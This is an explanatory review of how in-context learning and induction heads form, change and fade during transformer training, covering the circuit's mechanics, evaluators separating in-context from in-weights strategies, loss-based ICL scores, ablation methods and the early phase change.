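# How in-context learning mechanisms form, change and fade during transformer training

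## In-context learning, induction heads and why the moment of observation matters

In-context learning (ICL) is a neural network's ability to make predictions using information in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as acquiring new associations from the input alone and applying them. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, can often supply the fourth translation.

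Researchers had built networks that learn from a few examples before GPT-3, but they had to design the training to require it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe this earlier approach in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. The training procedure reshuffled the labels in every episode, so the network could succeed only by taking labels from the examples in front of it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed in-context learning even though its developers had not designed the training objective or the data to promote it. It was a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

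Because in-context learning (ICL) arises unplanned, it may appear at an unexpected point in training, only on some data, and it may not last. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, has traced ICL in small transformers to a circuit whose central part is the induction head. How that circuit works is fairly well understood, but most studies of circuits leave out how they develop during training.

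### Layers, attention heads and checkpoints

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Each position has a vector, a long list of numbers that at first encodes little more than the token there. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors as input and adds its results to them, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that layers "read" from and "write" to. What one layer writes stays there unless another deletes it.

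Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another. The other main part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position up to and including it. The larger the dot product between a position's key and the query, the more attention weight that position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head also uses a value matrix to compute a value vector for each position. It averages these vectors according to the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's vector. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies.

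Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the loss for that prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and close to zero when p is close to one. An optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower the average of these losses, called the training loss, and repeats this for many thousands or millions of steps. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They can run and analyse each checkpoint like a finished model, and a series of checkpoints from one training run shows how the network developed.

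### One answer, two strategies

Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from different alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Their transformer receives eight drawings, each followed by a label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label it must supply. Suppose the query shows a character labeled 212. The character has this label in every training sequence where it appears. Three of the eight drawings in the prompt also show this character, drawn by other people and each followed by 212.

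The network can use ICL to arrive at 212, by matching the query to the similar drawings in the prompt and copying the label that follows them. It can also use in-weights learning (IWL), ignoring the eight examples and recalling the label from an association stored in its weights during training. Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence of this kind, so an experimenter can't tell which one the network uses from the training loss or from the accuracy on these sequences. Finding out requires prompts on which the two strategies give different answers.

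ICL and IWL overlap more than the example suggests. Singh and colleagues note that ICL can depend in part on information stored in the weights, and that apparent IWL may involve some naive copying from the prompt. A hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), retrieves the label from the weights but requires that label to appear somewhere in the prompt.

The term ICL also has two common meanings, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. The first, which Brown and colleagues made popular with GPT-3, is solving a new task, such as a translation or a sum, from a few examples in the prompt. The character experiment is about ICL in this sense. The second, which goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues, is predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it. Partway through a chapter, a model can draw on the characters'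 names and the author's habits from earlier pages, so its loss falls as the text goes on, whether or not anything in the text resembles a task.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in the latter sense because it does not depend on which tasks someone selects. They concede that a general fall in loss does not isolate any particular behaviour. The two measures tend to move together on average, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

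### How an induction head completes a pattern

The simplest pattern a model can use from its context is repetition. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, B is a good prediction for the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs make this prediction.

In the sequence A B C D A, a network at the fifth position must predict the sixth token. A one-layer model struggles with this because when one of its heads scores how well position 2 matches position 5, the score depends on the tokens at those positions, B and A, and position 2 contains no information that A came just before it. The head can store a statistic from the training data, such as that B often follows A when B has occurred earlier. Elhage and colleagues call such rules skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram doesn't help with a pair of tokens that the training data never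 linked.

Two layers solve the problem using a different head in each. The first layer contains a previous-token head, which at every position attends mainly to the position just before and writes that token's identity into the current position's vector. The second layer contains the induction head. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys are computed from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head has written, so the key at each position encodes the token one step back.

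| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Match with the query "A" from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | no |
| 4 | D | "the token before was C" | no |
| 5 | A | "the token before was D" | no |

The induction head therefore attends mostly to position 2. It reads that token's own identity, B, and writes a vector to position 5, raising the score of B as the next token. If B does come next, the same steps at position 6 raise the score of C, so the circuit can reproduce whole passages.

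In a first-layer head, the attention score between positions i and j depends on tokens i and j. In the induction head, it depends on tokens i and j − 1, and it is large when they match. This part of the score can be written as Id ⊗ P ⊗ W, where Id (the identity) leaves the query side unchanged, P is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which shifts the key side by one place, and W is a matrix that gives high scores to identical tokens.

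Composition means that a later head uses an earlier head's output. Here the output enters the keys, so Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition. In Q-composition and V-composition, it enters the queries and values respectively. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot compose with one another, which explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

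They also tested their account on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) further supports the division of labour, using small transformers that choose between two labels shown in the prompt. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, which left only the route through the second layer, lowered accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore contribute to the answer almost entirely through the second layer.

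The task in that study is close to the character task, and the same circuit applies, with A as a drawing and B as its label. The match has to be approximate because no two drawings of a character are identical. Olsson and colleagues found attention heads in a large language model that seem to do this loose matching. One head attended to the corresponding words of an English sentence while the model processed its French and German translations, and it also copied random sequences. Based on such cases, they proposed that induction heads might account for most ICL in large models. They have causal evidence for small models but describe their evidence for large models as correlational.

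Because nobody could read the full wiring of large models from their weights, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must show prefix matching, meaning that it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and copying, meaning that it raises the score of the token it attends to. More than one mechanism can meet this definition. In GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, they saw signs of a different circuit, in which an early head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position codes. The induction head then shifts those codes forward by one place and attends to the tokens there. Both mechanisms predict the token that followed the earlier occurrence, so the behavioural test can show that a head completes the pattern but can't identify which mechanism it uses.

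### Why one checkpoint may mislead

A researcher could establish everything in this account of the circuit from a single copy of the weights. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics, criticizes most circuit analysis for covering only one model and often only one checkpoint. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from a different random start, or halfway through training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model.

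Naomi Saphra made this case earlier in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). Some structures in a trained network may be like the human tailbone, unused and left over from an earlier stage, and an analyst who sees only the final state can easily invent a purpose for them. She advises repeating the analysis at several intermediate checkpoints. She allows that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. The claim that a given head in a given checkpoint copies B after A B … A also needs none. The rest of the training run matters when the analyst goes on to explain why the head is there or to claim that the model relies on it in general.

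How much the moment of observation matters depends on how much circuits change during training, and the evidence on that is mixed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that a circuit's overall algorithm often remains stable even as individual components change, and concludes that circuits found at the end of training can be informative about models trained for longer. But Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form suddenly, in a narrow window early in training, and Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can emerge and later give way to in-weights learning while the training loss keeps falling. In a run that did both, an early checkpoint would have no induction heads, a middle one would show the model learning from its prompt, and a late one would show it using labels stored in its weights. The loss curve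 would not show that in-context learning was fading.

The sudden arrival concerns the fall in loss at later tokens in language models, while the disappearance concerns the use of labels in the prompt by transformers trained on synthetic sequences. Together, these two results therefore don't show that a large language model loses its induction heads if training goes on long enough.

Olsson and colleagues warn that a lot could be changing inside a model while its measured ICL stays constant, so they consider their case for induction heads stronger at the moment of the sudden change than at the end of training. Whether ICL lasts also matters to developers, who often train small models for far longer than is efficient for training alone because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. According to Singh and colleagues, this practice relies on the unstated assumption that an ability that depends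 on ICL, once it has emerged, will remain as long as the loss goes down.

An investigator who finds an induction head in a saved model therefore has to ask when it formed and whether the ability to learn from the prompt arrived with it. They also need to establish which features of the training data produced it, since the same architecture may settle on IWL when trained on other data. They then have to ask whether the mechanism lasts under further training and, if it fades, what replaces it. Finally, they have to decide which conclusions a single checkpoint can support. If removing the head from the finished model destroys its ICL, this shows that the head is necessary at that checkpoint but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

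## Measuring which strategy a model is using

Training loss and accuracy can't distinguish between strategies that all give the right answer, so researchers build evaluators, which are test sets where only one strategy, or a known mix of strategies, succeeds. They run these evaluators on saved checkpoints without updating the weights.

How well researchers can measure which strategy a model is using depends on how much they control. In the character task, they assign every label and can swap or remove labels. In regression tasks, they can compare the network's outputs with an exact formula for each strategy. Language models learn from ordinary text, where nobody knows which strategy a given prediction requires, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

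### Four evaluators for the character task

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a small version of the character task. Each prompt contains two drawings, each followed by its label, and then the query drawing. They flipped and rotated the Omniglot characters to get 12,984 classes and trained on 12,800 of them, with 20 drawings per class. Their transformer had two attention layers and no MLPs.

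The training sequences are bursty, meaning that an item tends to recur within one sequence although it is rare overall. One of the two labeled drawings always shares the query's class, which would happen in only about one sequence in 6,400 if their classes were random. Copying that drawing's label therefore always works, as does recalling the label from the weights. In the longer sequences of Singh and colleagues' 2023 study, three of the eight drawings shared the query's class. The researchers included three drawings from one other class so that the network couldn't succeed by copying the most frequent label.

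Suppose training paired character X with label 24, Y with 25, A with 31 and B with 58. The query is a new drawing of X.

| Sequence | Labeled drawings in the prompt | ICL gives | IWL gives | CIWL gives | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL evaluator | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 or 1 at random | 0 |
| IWL evaluator | A 31, B 58 | 31 or 58 at random | 24 | 31 or 58 at random | 24 |
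| CIWL evaluator | A 24, B 58 | 24 or 58 at random | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip evaluator | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 |

The ICL evaluator replaces the trained labels with 0 and 1, so the associations in the weights are useless and the network has to get the pairing from the prompt. The choice of labels seems to matter little, since the results hardly changed when Singh and colleagues tried other pairs, such as 15 and 20.

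In the IWL evaluator, neither the query's class nor its label appears in the prompt, so the network has nothing useful to copy. The CIWL evaluator is the same except that the correct label appears in the prompt, next to a drawing of the wrong character. A network that recalls labels from its weights would pass both tests. If a network scores above chance on the CIWL evaluator but only at chance on the IWL evaluator, Singh and colleagues call its strategy CIWL. Such a network has stored the link between X and 24, but it can output 24 only when its attention heads can copy a 24 from the prompt.

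The distinction is easy to miss. In 2023 the team described the strategy that replaced ICL as in-weights learning, even though accuracy on the IWL evaluator was rising very slowly while training accuracy was 100%. In an appendix, they tested a variant with the correct label next to a wrong drawing. The networks did better on it, which the team attributed to copying. Two years later, they made the same comparison with a smaller network and began treating the hybrid as a separate strategy.

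The Flip evaluator measures which strategy a network uses when ICL and CIWL give different answers. The prompt swaps the trained labels of X and Y, so X now has 25 and Y has 24. When the query is X, a network using ICL matches it to the drawing of X in the prompt and copies the label that follows, 25. A network using CIWL uses the trained association between X and 24 to find that label next to Y, and answers 24. Since 25 counts as correct, an accuracy of 1 means pure ICL and 0 means pure CIWL.

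A network can do well on the ICL and CIWL evaluators at the same checkpoint, because in each of those tests only one strategy gives a usable answer. These two evaluators therefore show whether a strategy is available, and Flip shows which one dominates. Flip can't distinguish CIWL from pure IWL, because both give the answer 24, so interpreting its results also requires the IWL evaluator.

### Chance levels and restricted outputs

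The network gives a probability to each of the 12,800 labels, but Singh and colleagues usually compare only the two labels in the prompt and count the more probable one as the answer. Chance on this measure, called in-context accuracy, is 0.5 for the ICL, CIWL and Flip evaluators, so their curves can share one graph. The IWL evaluator's correct label isn't in the prompt, so for it they use ordinary accuracy over all labels, where chance is 1 in 12,800, or about 0.008%.

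Because of the restriction, in-context accuracy measures which of two labels the network prefers, rather than which label it would output. Suppose that on an ICL sequence the network gives label 24 a probability of 0.6, label 0 a probability of 0.002 and label 1 a probability of 0.001. If 0 is correct, the sequence is scored as correct, even though the network would have answered 24.

One of their ablations shows how much the two scoring methods can differ. After a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy on the IWL evaluator was 0.08%, or one correct answer in 1,250, which is ten times chance but which they thought might be noise. When they removed every attention head, so that no information from the prompt could reach the query, the network still scored the right label higher than the alternative on 62.46% of CIWL sequences, compared with 98.74% with the heads in place. The weights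 therefore did hold some pure in-weights knowledge, which helped the network choose between two labels even though it was too weak to pick the right one out of 12,800.

A Flip accuracy of 0.5 is ambiguous for a similar reason. It can mean that ICL and CIWL are evenly balanced, but an untrained network choosing between two labels also scores about 0.5. If accuracy on the ICL and CIWL evaluators is well above chance at the same checkpoint, an even balance is much more likely.

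### Unfamiliar test sequences

All four evaluators lie outside the training distribution, since the network never trained on a swapped pair or on a prompt without the query's class. A low score may therefore mean either that the network lacks the strategy or that the unfamiliar prompt disrupts it. The problem is clearest with the IWL evaluator. Accuracy on the IWL test was much higher in earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues, where some training sequences had the same form as the test, with no match for the query in the prompt. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the test being closer to those networks' training data.

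The choice of evaluator also affects when ICL seems to fade. In 2023 the team trained networks on fixed image embeddings (vectors that a separately trained network had computed from the drawings) and tested them with both the standard ICL evaluator and a flipped one. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on the flipped evaluator rose above 0.5 and then fell, while accuracy on the standard one showed no visible decline by the end of the run. Someone who used only the standard evaluator would have dated the change later, or missed it. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on the flipped evaluator never reached 0.5, so these networks never fully overrode the labels they had learned.

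The model's attention patterns provide a partial check. Singh and colleagues found that the patterns on ordinary training sequences resembled those on the CIWL and Flip sequences, which makes it less likely that the unfamiliar prompts triggered some unrelated behaviour.

### Two formulas for regression

Other researchers study ICL with numbers instead of images. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses a setting that Raventós and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each task is a vector β, and the output for an input x is y = βᵀx plus random noise with variance σ². The experimenter draws T training tasks once from a standard normal distribution. Each training prompt uses one of these tasks and contains L examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_L, y_L), followed by a query input x_q. The network must predict the output for x_q without being given β.

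The best strategy for the training prompts is to assume that the task is one of the T training tasks. This gives the memorising solution, also known as dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error:

f_mem = Σₜ wₜ βₜᵀx_q / Σₜ wₜ, where wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − βₜᵀxᵢ)² / 2σ²)

It averages the predictions of all training tasks, and a task gets a large weight wₜ if it fits the examples in the prompt well. The best strategy for tasks freshly drawn from the normal distribution is the generalising solution, which is ridge regression on the prompt:

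f_gen = x_qᵀ (XXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ Xy

Here the columns of X are the example inputs, y is the list of their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line to the examples but shrinks its slope towards zero, more so when the data are noisier. The formula doesn't contain the training tasks.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the two can differ. The training tasks are +1 and −1, so the network has trained only on the lines y = x and y = −x. The value of σ² is 0.25. The new task is 0.5, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The query is also x = 1, so the true output is 0.5.

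For ridge regression, XXᵀ is 1 and Xy is 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. For the memorising solution, task +1 has an error of 0.5 on the example, so its weight is exp(−0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.607. Task −1 has an error of 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.011. Almost all the weight is on task +1, so the prediction is (0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011) ≈ 0.96.

With four copies of the same example, ridge regression gets closer to the truth, predicting 0.47, while the memorising solution gets further from it, predicting almost exactly 1. The memorising solution is more accurate on a training task. If the example is x = 1 and y = 1, which fits task +1 perfectly, it predicts 0.999 and ridge regression predicts 0.80.

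The two solutions therefore disagree on training prompts as well, unlike the strategies in the character task, and the memorising one has the lower training loss. But a falling training loss still can't show whether a network can generalise. The loss falls while the network approaches ridge regression, and it falls further if the network then moves on to the memorising solution. With a large number of training tasks the two formulas also become hard to tell apart on training prompts, because the set of tasks comes to resemble the normal distribution they came from. (How many tasks a network needs before it favours ridge regression is an empirical matter.)

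Turnbull and Simon measure mean squared error separately on training tasks and novel tasks, and compare both with the errors of the two formulas. As a model moves from the generalising to the memorising solution, its error falls on training tasks and rises on novel ones.

Agreement with a formula doesn't show how a model computes its predictions, so a transformer that matches ridge regression need not contain a circuit that carries out ridge regression step by step. Turnbull and Simon found the same move from ridge regression to the memorising solution in kernel regression, a method with fixed features that has no attention heads and can't form circuits. As they gave it more training data, its error on novel tasks first came close to that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising solution.

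### Scoring in-context learning in language models

For language models, Olsson and colleagues define the ICL score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the context. Some later work reverses the subtraction so that higher is better, as do Olsson and colleagues in parts of their analysis. They chose the two tokens somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices led to the same conclusions. By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of their 512-token texts.

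In their models with more than one layer, the difference settled at about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). This means the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

Because the score is a difference, it can stay the same while the model improves. Suppose the losses at tokens 50 and 500 are 3.0 and 2.6, and further training lowers them to 2.6 and 2.2. The score is −0.4 both times. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the same drop in loss is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss and may require additional mechanisms.

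The score can improve when the model gets worse. In small models without MLPs, removing most heads other than the induction heads increased measured ICL. Olsson and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of the language or from the context. When removing heads weakens that knowledge, the context improves predictions more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens.

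The score may also have little to do with the ability to learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared it with few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a prompt with ten worked examples, averaged over 19 language tasks. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the score more than removing function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. They recommend calling Olsson and colleagues' score the token-loss difference and keeping the name ICL for few-shot learning.

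### Finding heads by their attention

The induction score, or prefix-matching score, is calculated for a single attention head. Yin and Steinhardt give the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At each token of the second copy, they record how much attention the head pays to the token that followed it in the first copy. If the sequence is K, R, D, … and the head is at the second K, only its attention to the first R counts. They average over 1,000 random sequences and scale the result between 0 and 1. An ideal induction head scores close to 1, while a previous-token head scores close to 0 because it attends to the token just before the current one.

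The score measures only where a head attends. A head can attend to a position and move almost nothing from it, because its output also depends on the value vectors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) partly corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaling the results to sum to one. Heads often attend to the marker that opens the prompt when they have little to do. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on that marker, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a word whose value vector has length 2. The correction raises the word's share from 20% to 83%.

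The same team also tested directly what each head contributes. They took a prompt in which a random sequence repeats and corrupted it by replacing the first copy with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They then used a method called activation patching, running the model on the corrupted prompt but replacing one head's output with its output from the original run. If this raises the probability of the correct next token, the head's output carries information about that token.

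In Llama-2-7b, the attention score and the patching score had a correlation of 0.63, so attention accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in how much heads contribute to copying. The attention score is a reasonable way to find candidate heads, but it is a poor substitute for patching, which tests their causal effect.

Using random tokens also limits what the induction score can detect. Feucht and colleagues found heads that copy whole words and attend to a word's last token, even when the word has several tokens. For these heads, the correlation between attention to that last token and a patching score for copying words was only 0.44. A string of random tokens contains no such words, so a head that matters for copying meaning may get a low induction score.

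For the character task, researchers can measure attention selectivity, which is a head's attention to the correct label in the prompt minus its attention to the incorrect one. On a training sequence, ICL and CIWL both favour the label 24 next to X, so the measure can't separate them. Singh and colleagues therefore used Flip sequences. In the example above, a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on 25 and 0.1 on 24 has a selectivity of +0.7, which fits ICL. If the two values are swapped, selectivity is −0.7, which fits CIWL.

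To test whether attention to a label determines the answer, researchers removed all but one second-layer head and manually set how that head divided its attention between the two labels. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 CIWL sequences. The network gave the correct label more often when the head attended to it more, which shows that the head copies what it attends to.

A head can have a different effect on its own than in the full network. Singh and colleagues found that sharpening one head's attention raised accuracy when the other heads were removed, but often lowered it when all the heads were active. Averages hide these interactions because the heads had nearly identical attention patterns on average but could behave quite differently on individual sequences.

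### Removing heads

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Researchers disagree about what to put in its place. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, which can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Performance may then fall because the input is unusual, not because the model has lost something the head computed. Mean ablation reduces this problem by substituting the head's average output over many prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and found that their main results also held when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

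MLPs make it harder to interpret the effect of removing a head. In a model with only attention layers, the output is close to a sum of contributions from separate heads, so removing one head gives a fair estimate of its share. Olsson and colleagues point out two ways this estimate can be wrong when the model has MLPs. Removing a head may shift an MLP's inputs enough to disrupt it, even if the head had no meaningful role. Or an MLP may use two heads but work well enough with either one, so removing just one appears harmless.

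Feucht and colleagues found a similar redundancy at a larger scale. When they removed the heads in Llama-2-7b that copy single tokens, the model could no longer repeat nonsense strings, but it could still copy lists of English words. It could also copy English words when they instead removed the heads that copy whole words. Someone who tested only English copying, and removed one group at a time, would conclude that neither group matters for it.

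When a head belongs to two categories, ablating it can show that a model needs the head, but not which function the model needs it for. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. But some of those heads also ranked high as function-vector heads. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads intact in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

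## Locating the formation of induction heads

To find when a mechanism forms, researchers need to measure at least the behaviour and the circuit at each of a series of checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues measured both for induction heads in 34 language models, and later experiments on how these heads form build on their results.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a paper from Anthropic, trained small models with one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only, for about 10 billion tokens each. Each small model has 200 checkpoints, saved every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens. The paper also studied six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, that Anthropic used in several other projects. These have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, saved at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on the same dataset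 received the same text in the same order.

### An abrupt change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training. The gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. Elsewhere they give about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, so the window is approximate.

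The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. In the small attention-only models, these heads were in the last layer, while in the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network. The one-layer models never formed induction heads or gained much ICL.

The training loss also showed a "bump" at this point, where it fell more steeply for a while. This was the only part of the run where the loss's decline sped up instead of slowing down. Olsson and colleagues find this notable because the loss is averaged over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. They call the whole event a phase change, meaning a rapid change within a short part of training.

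Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of Harry Potter before and after the window. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the last piece of "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that completes repeated patterns would cause both changes, whereas a general improvement in the model would not explain why some predictions got worse. The researchers offer the passage only as an illustration.

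A change in the training settings might also change the shape of several curves at once. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' phase change window. But the one-layer models went through the same increase without a bump, so it can't be the whole explanation. The small models also went through the phase change in the same way when trained on a different dataset made up only of books.

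All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and ICL might share a cause. For example, the model may learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that use the context.

### Moving the change by altering the architecture

To go beyond correlation, they altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, and in an ordinary transformer an earlier head has to supply it. In the "smeared key" models, every head could mix the previous position's key into the current one:

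k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In the sequence A B C D A, a head with s close to 0 has a key at position 2 that encodes A. The query at position 5 also encodes A, so the head attends to position 2 and can copy B without help from an earlier layer.

With this modification, one-layer models went through the phase change and gained ICL for the first time, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The one-layer result makes it less likely that ICL depends on a broader ability to combine layers, because a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to combine with. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in ICL, but add that larger models might have other mechanisms as well.

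They also removed attention heads one at a time from every checkpoint of the small models, while keeping the attention patterns from the intact model. Removing a previous-token head therefore didn't change where the induction head attended. This method measures what each head contributes to the answer, but not its effect on where other heads attend. In small attention-only models, almost all ICL came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

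They didn't run these ablations on the large models. The cost of removing every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so it is about 10,000 times higher for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters. Olsson and colleagues rate the strength of their evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads cause some ICL | Induction heads cause most ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
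| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence supports two separate claims. The ablations show that a trained model's ICL depends on its induction heads at a given checkpoint, while the smeared-key experiment shows that making the circuit easier to build makes ICL appear earlier. Neither experiment explains why the circuit forms so suddenly.

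### How gradual learning produces a sudden drop

The loss can fall suddenly when several parts of a circuit are useful only together, even though the optimiser changes the weights a little at a time. A previous-token head does little for the prediction unless a later head uses what it writes, and the later head has nothing to match until the previous-token head writes something.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* illustrates this with a model in which the output is the product of three learned vectors. A version with three single numbers a, b and c shows the same effect. The loss is (1 − abc)², so it reaches zero when the product is 1. The gradient, which determines how much the optimiser changes each number, has the following size for a:

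2(1 − abc)·bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this gradient is 2 × 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If a is the only number to learn, the loss is (1 − a)² and the gradient is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is about 90 times as large. In the first case, the optimiser changes each number slowly because the other two are still small.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the three numbers develop like this:

| Step | Each of a, b and c | Loss |
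|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.998 |
| about 250 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| about 410 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| about 480 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The loss takes more than half of the run to fall by 2%, although every number has doubled by then. Most of the drop happens in the last 70 steps. When *a* is the only number being learned, it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 110 steps, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning.

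If all three numbers started at exactly zero, every gradient would be zero and the numbers would never change. Such a point is called a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions further away. A network that starts near one spends a long time on a plateau.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

To test whether real induction heads form this way, the same study trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a version of the character task. Each prompt contained two labeled drawings and a query, with the labels assigned at random in every sequence, so the network could only succeed with ICL. There were 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five possible labels.

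The network first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy and a loss of about 0.69. Chance was 20%, so it had learned to give one of the two labels in the prompt but not to pick the right one. Then the loss dropped suddenly, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads appeared in the second layer. The network also succeeded on characters and label pairs that were not in its training data.

The researchers then repeated the training while clamping parts of the circuit, or holding chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce. Clamping a component from the first training step shows how the remaining parts develop when that component already works, which ablating a saved checkpoint does not show.

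These experiments left only one head active in the second layer and divided the circuit into three subcircuits. The first is the previous-token head in layer 1. The second matches the induction head's query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
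| Attention of one first-layer head to the previous token | Everything else | Much as before |
| Layer 1 | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

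When only one subcircuit was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, and when two or more were left, it still fell abruptly, as the product model predicts. Earlier accounts concentrated on how the head finds the right token and often assumed copying was easy, but these experiments suggest that copying also affects when the circuit forms. No clamp left layer 1 as the only part to learn, so the evidence that layer 1 would form smoothly by itself is indirect. The layer 1 clamp also made the task slightly easier, because it supplied the first layer's output separately instead of adding it to the rest of the residual stream.

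The researchers clamped activations because fixing the weights gave misleading results. When they put a trained first layer from one network into another with a different random initialization, the second layer learned much more slowly than it did with a first layer trained from its own initialization. Both first layers did the same job but wrote their results in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn where to read them.

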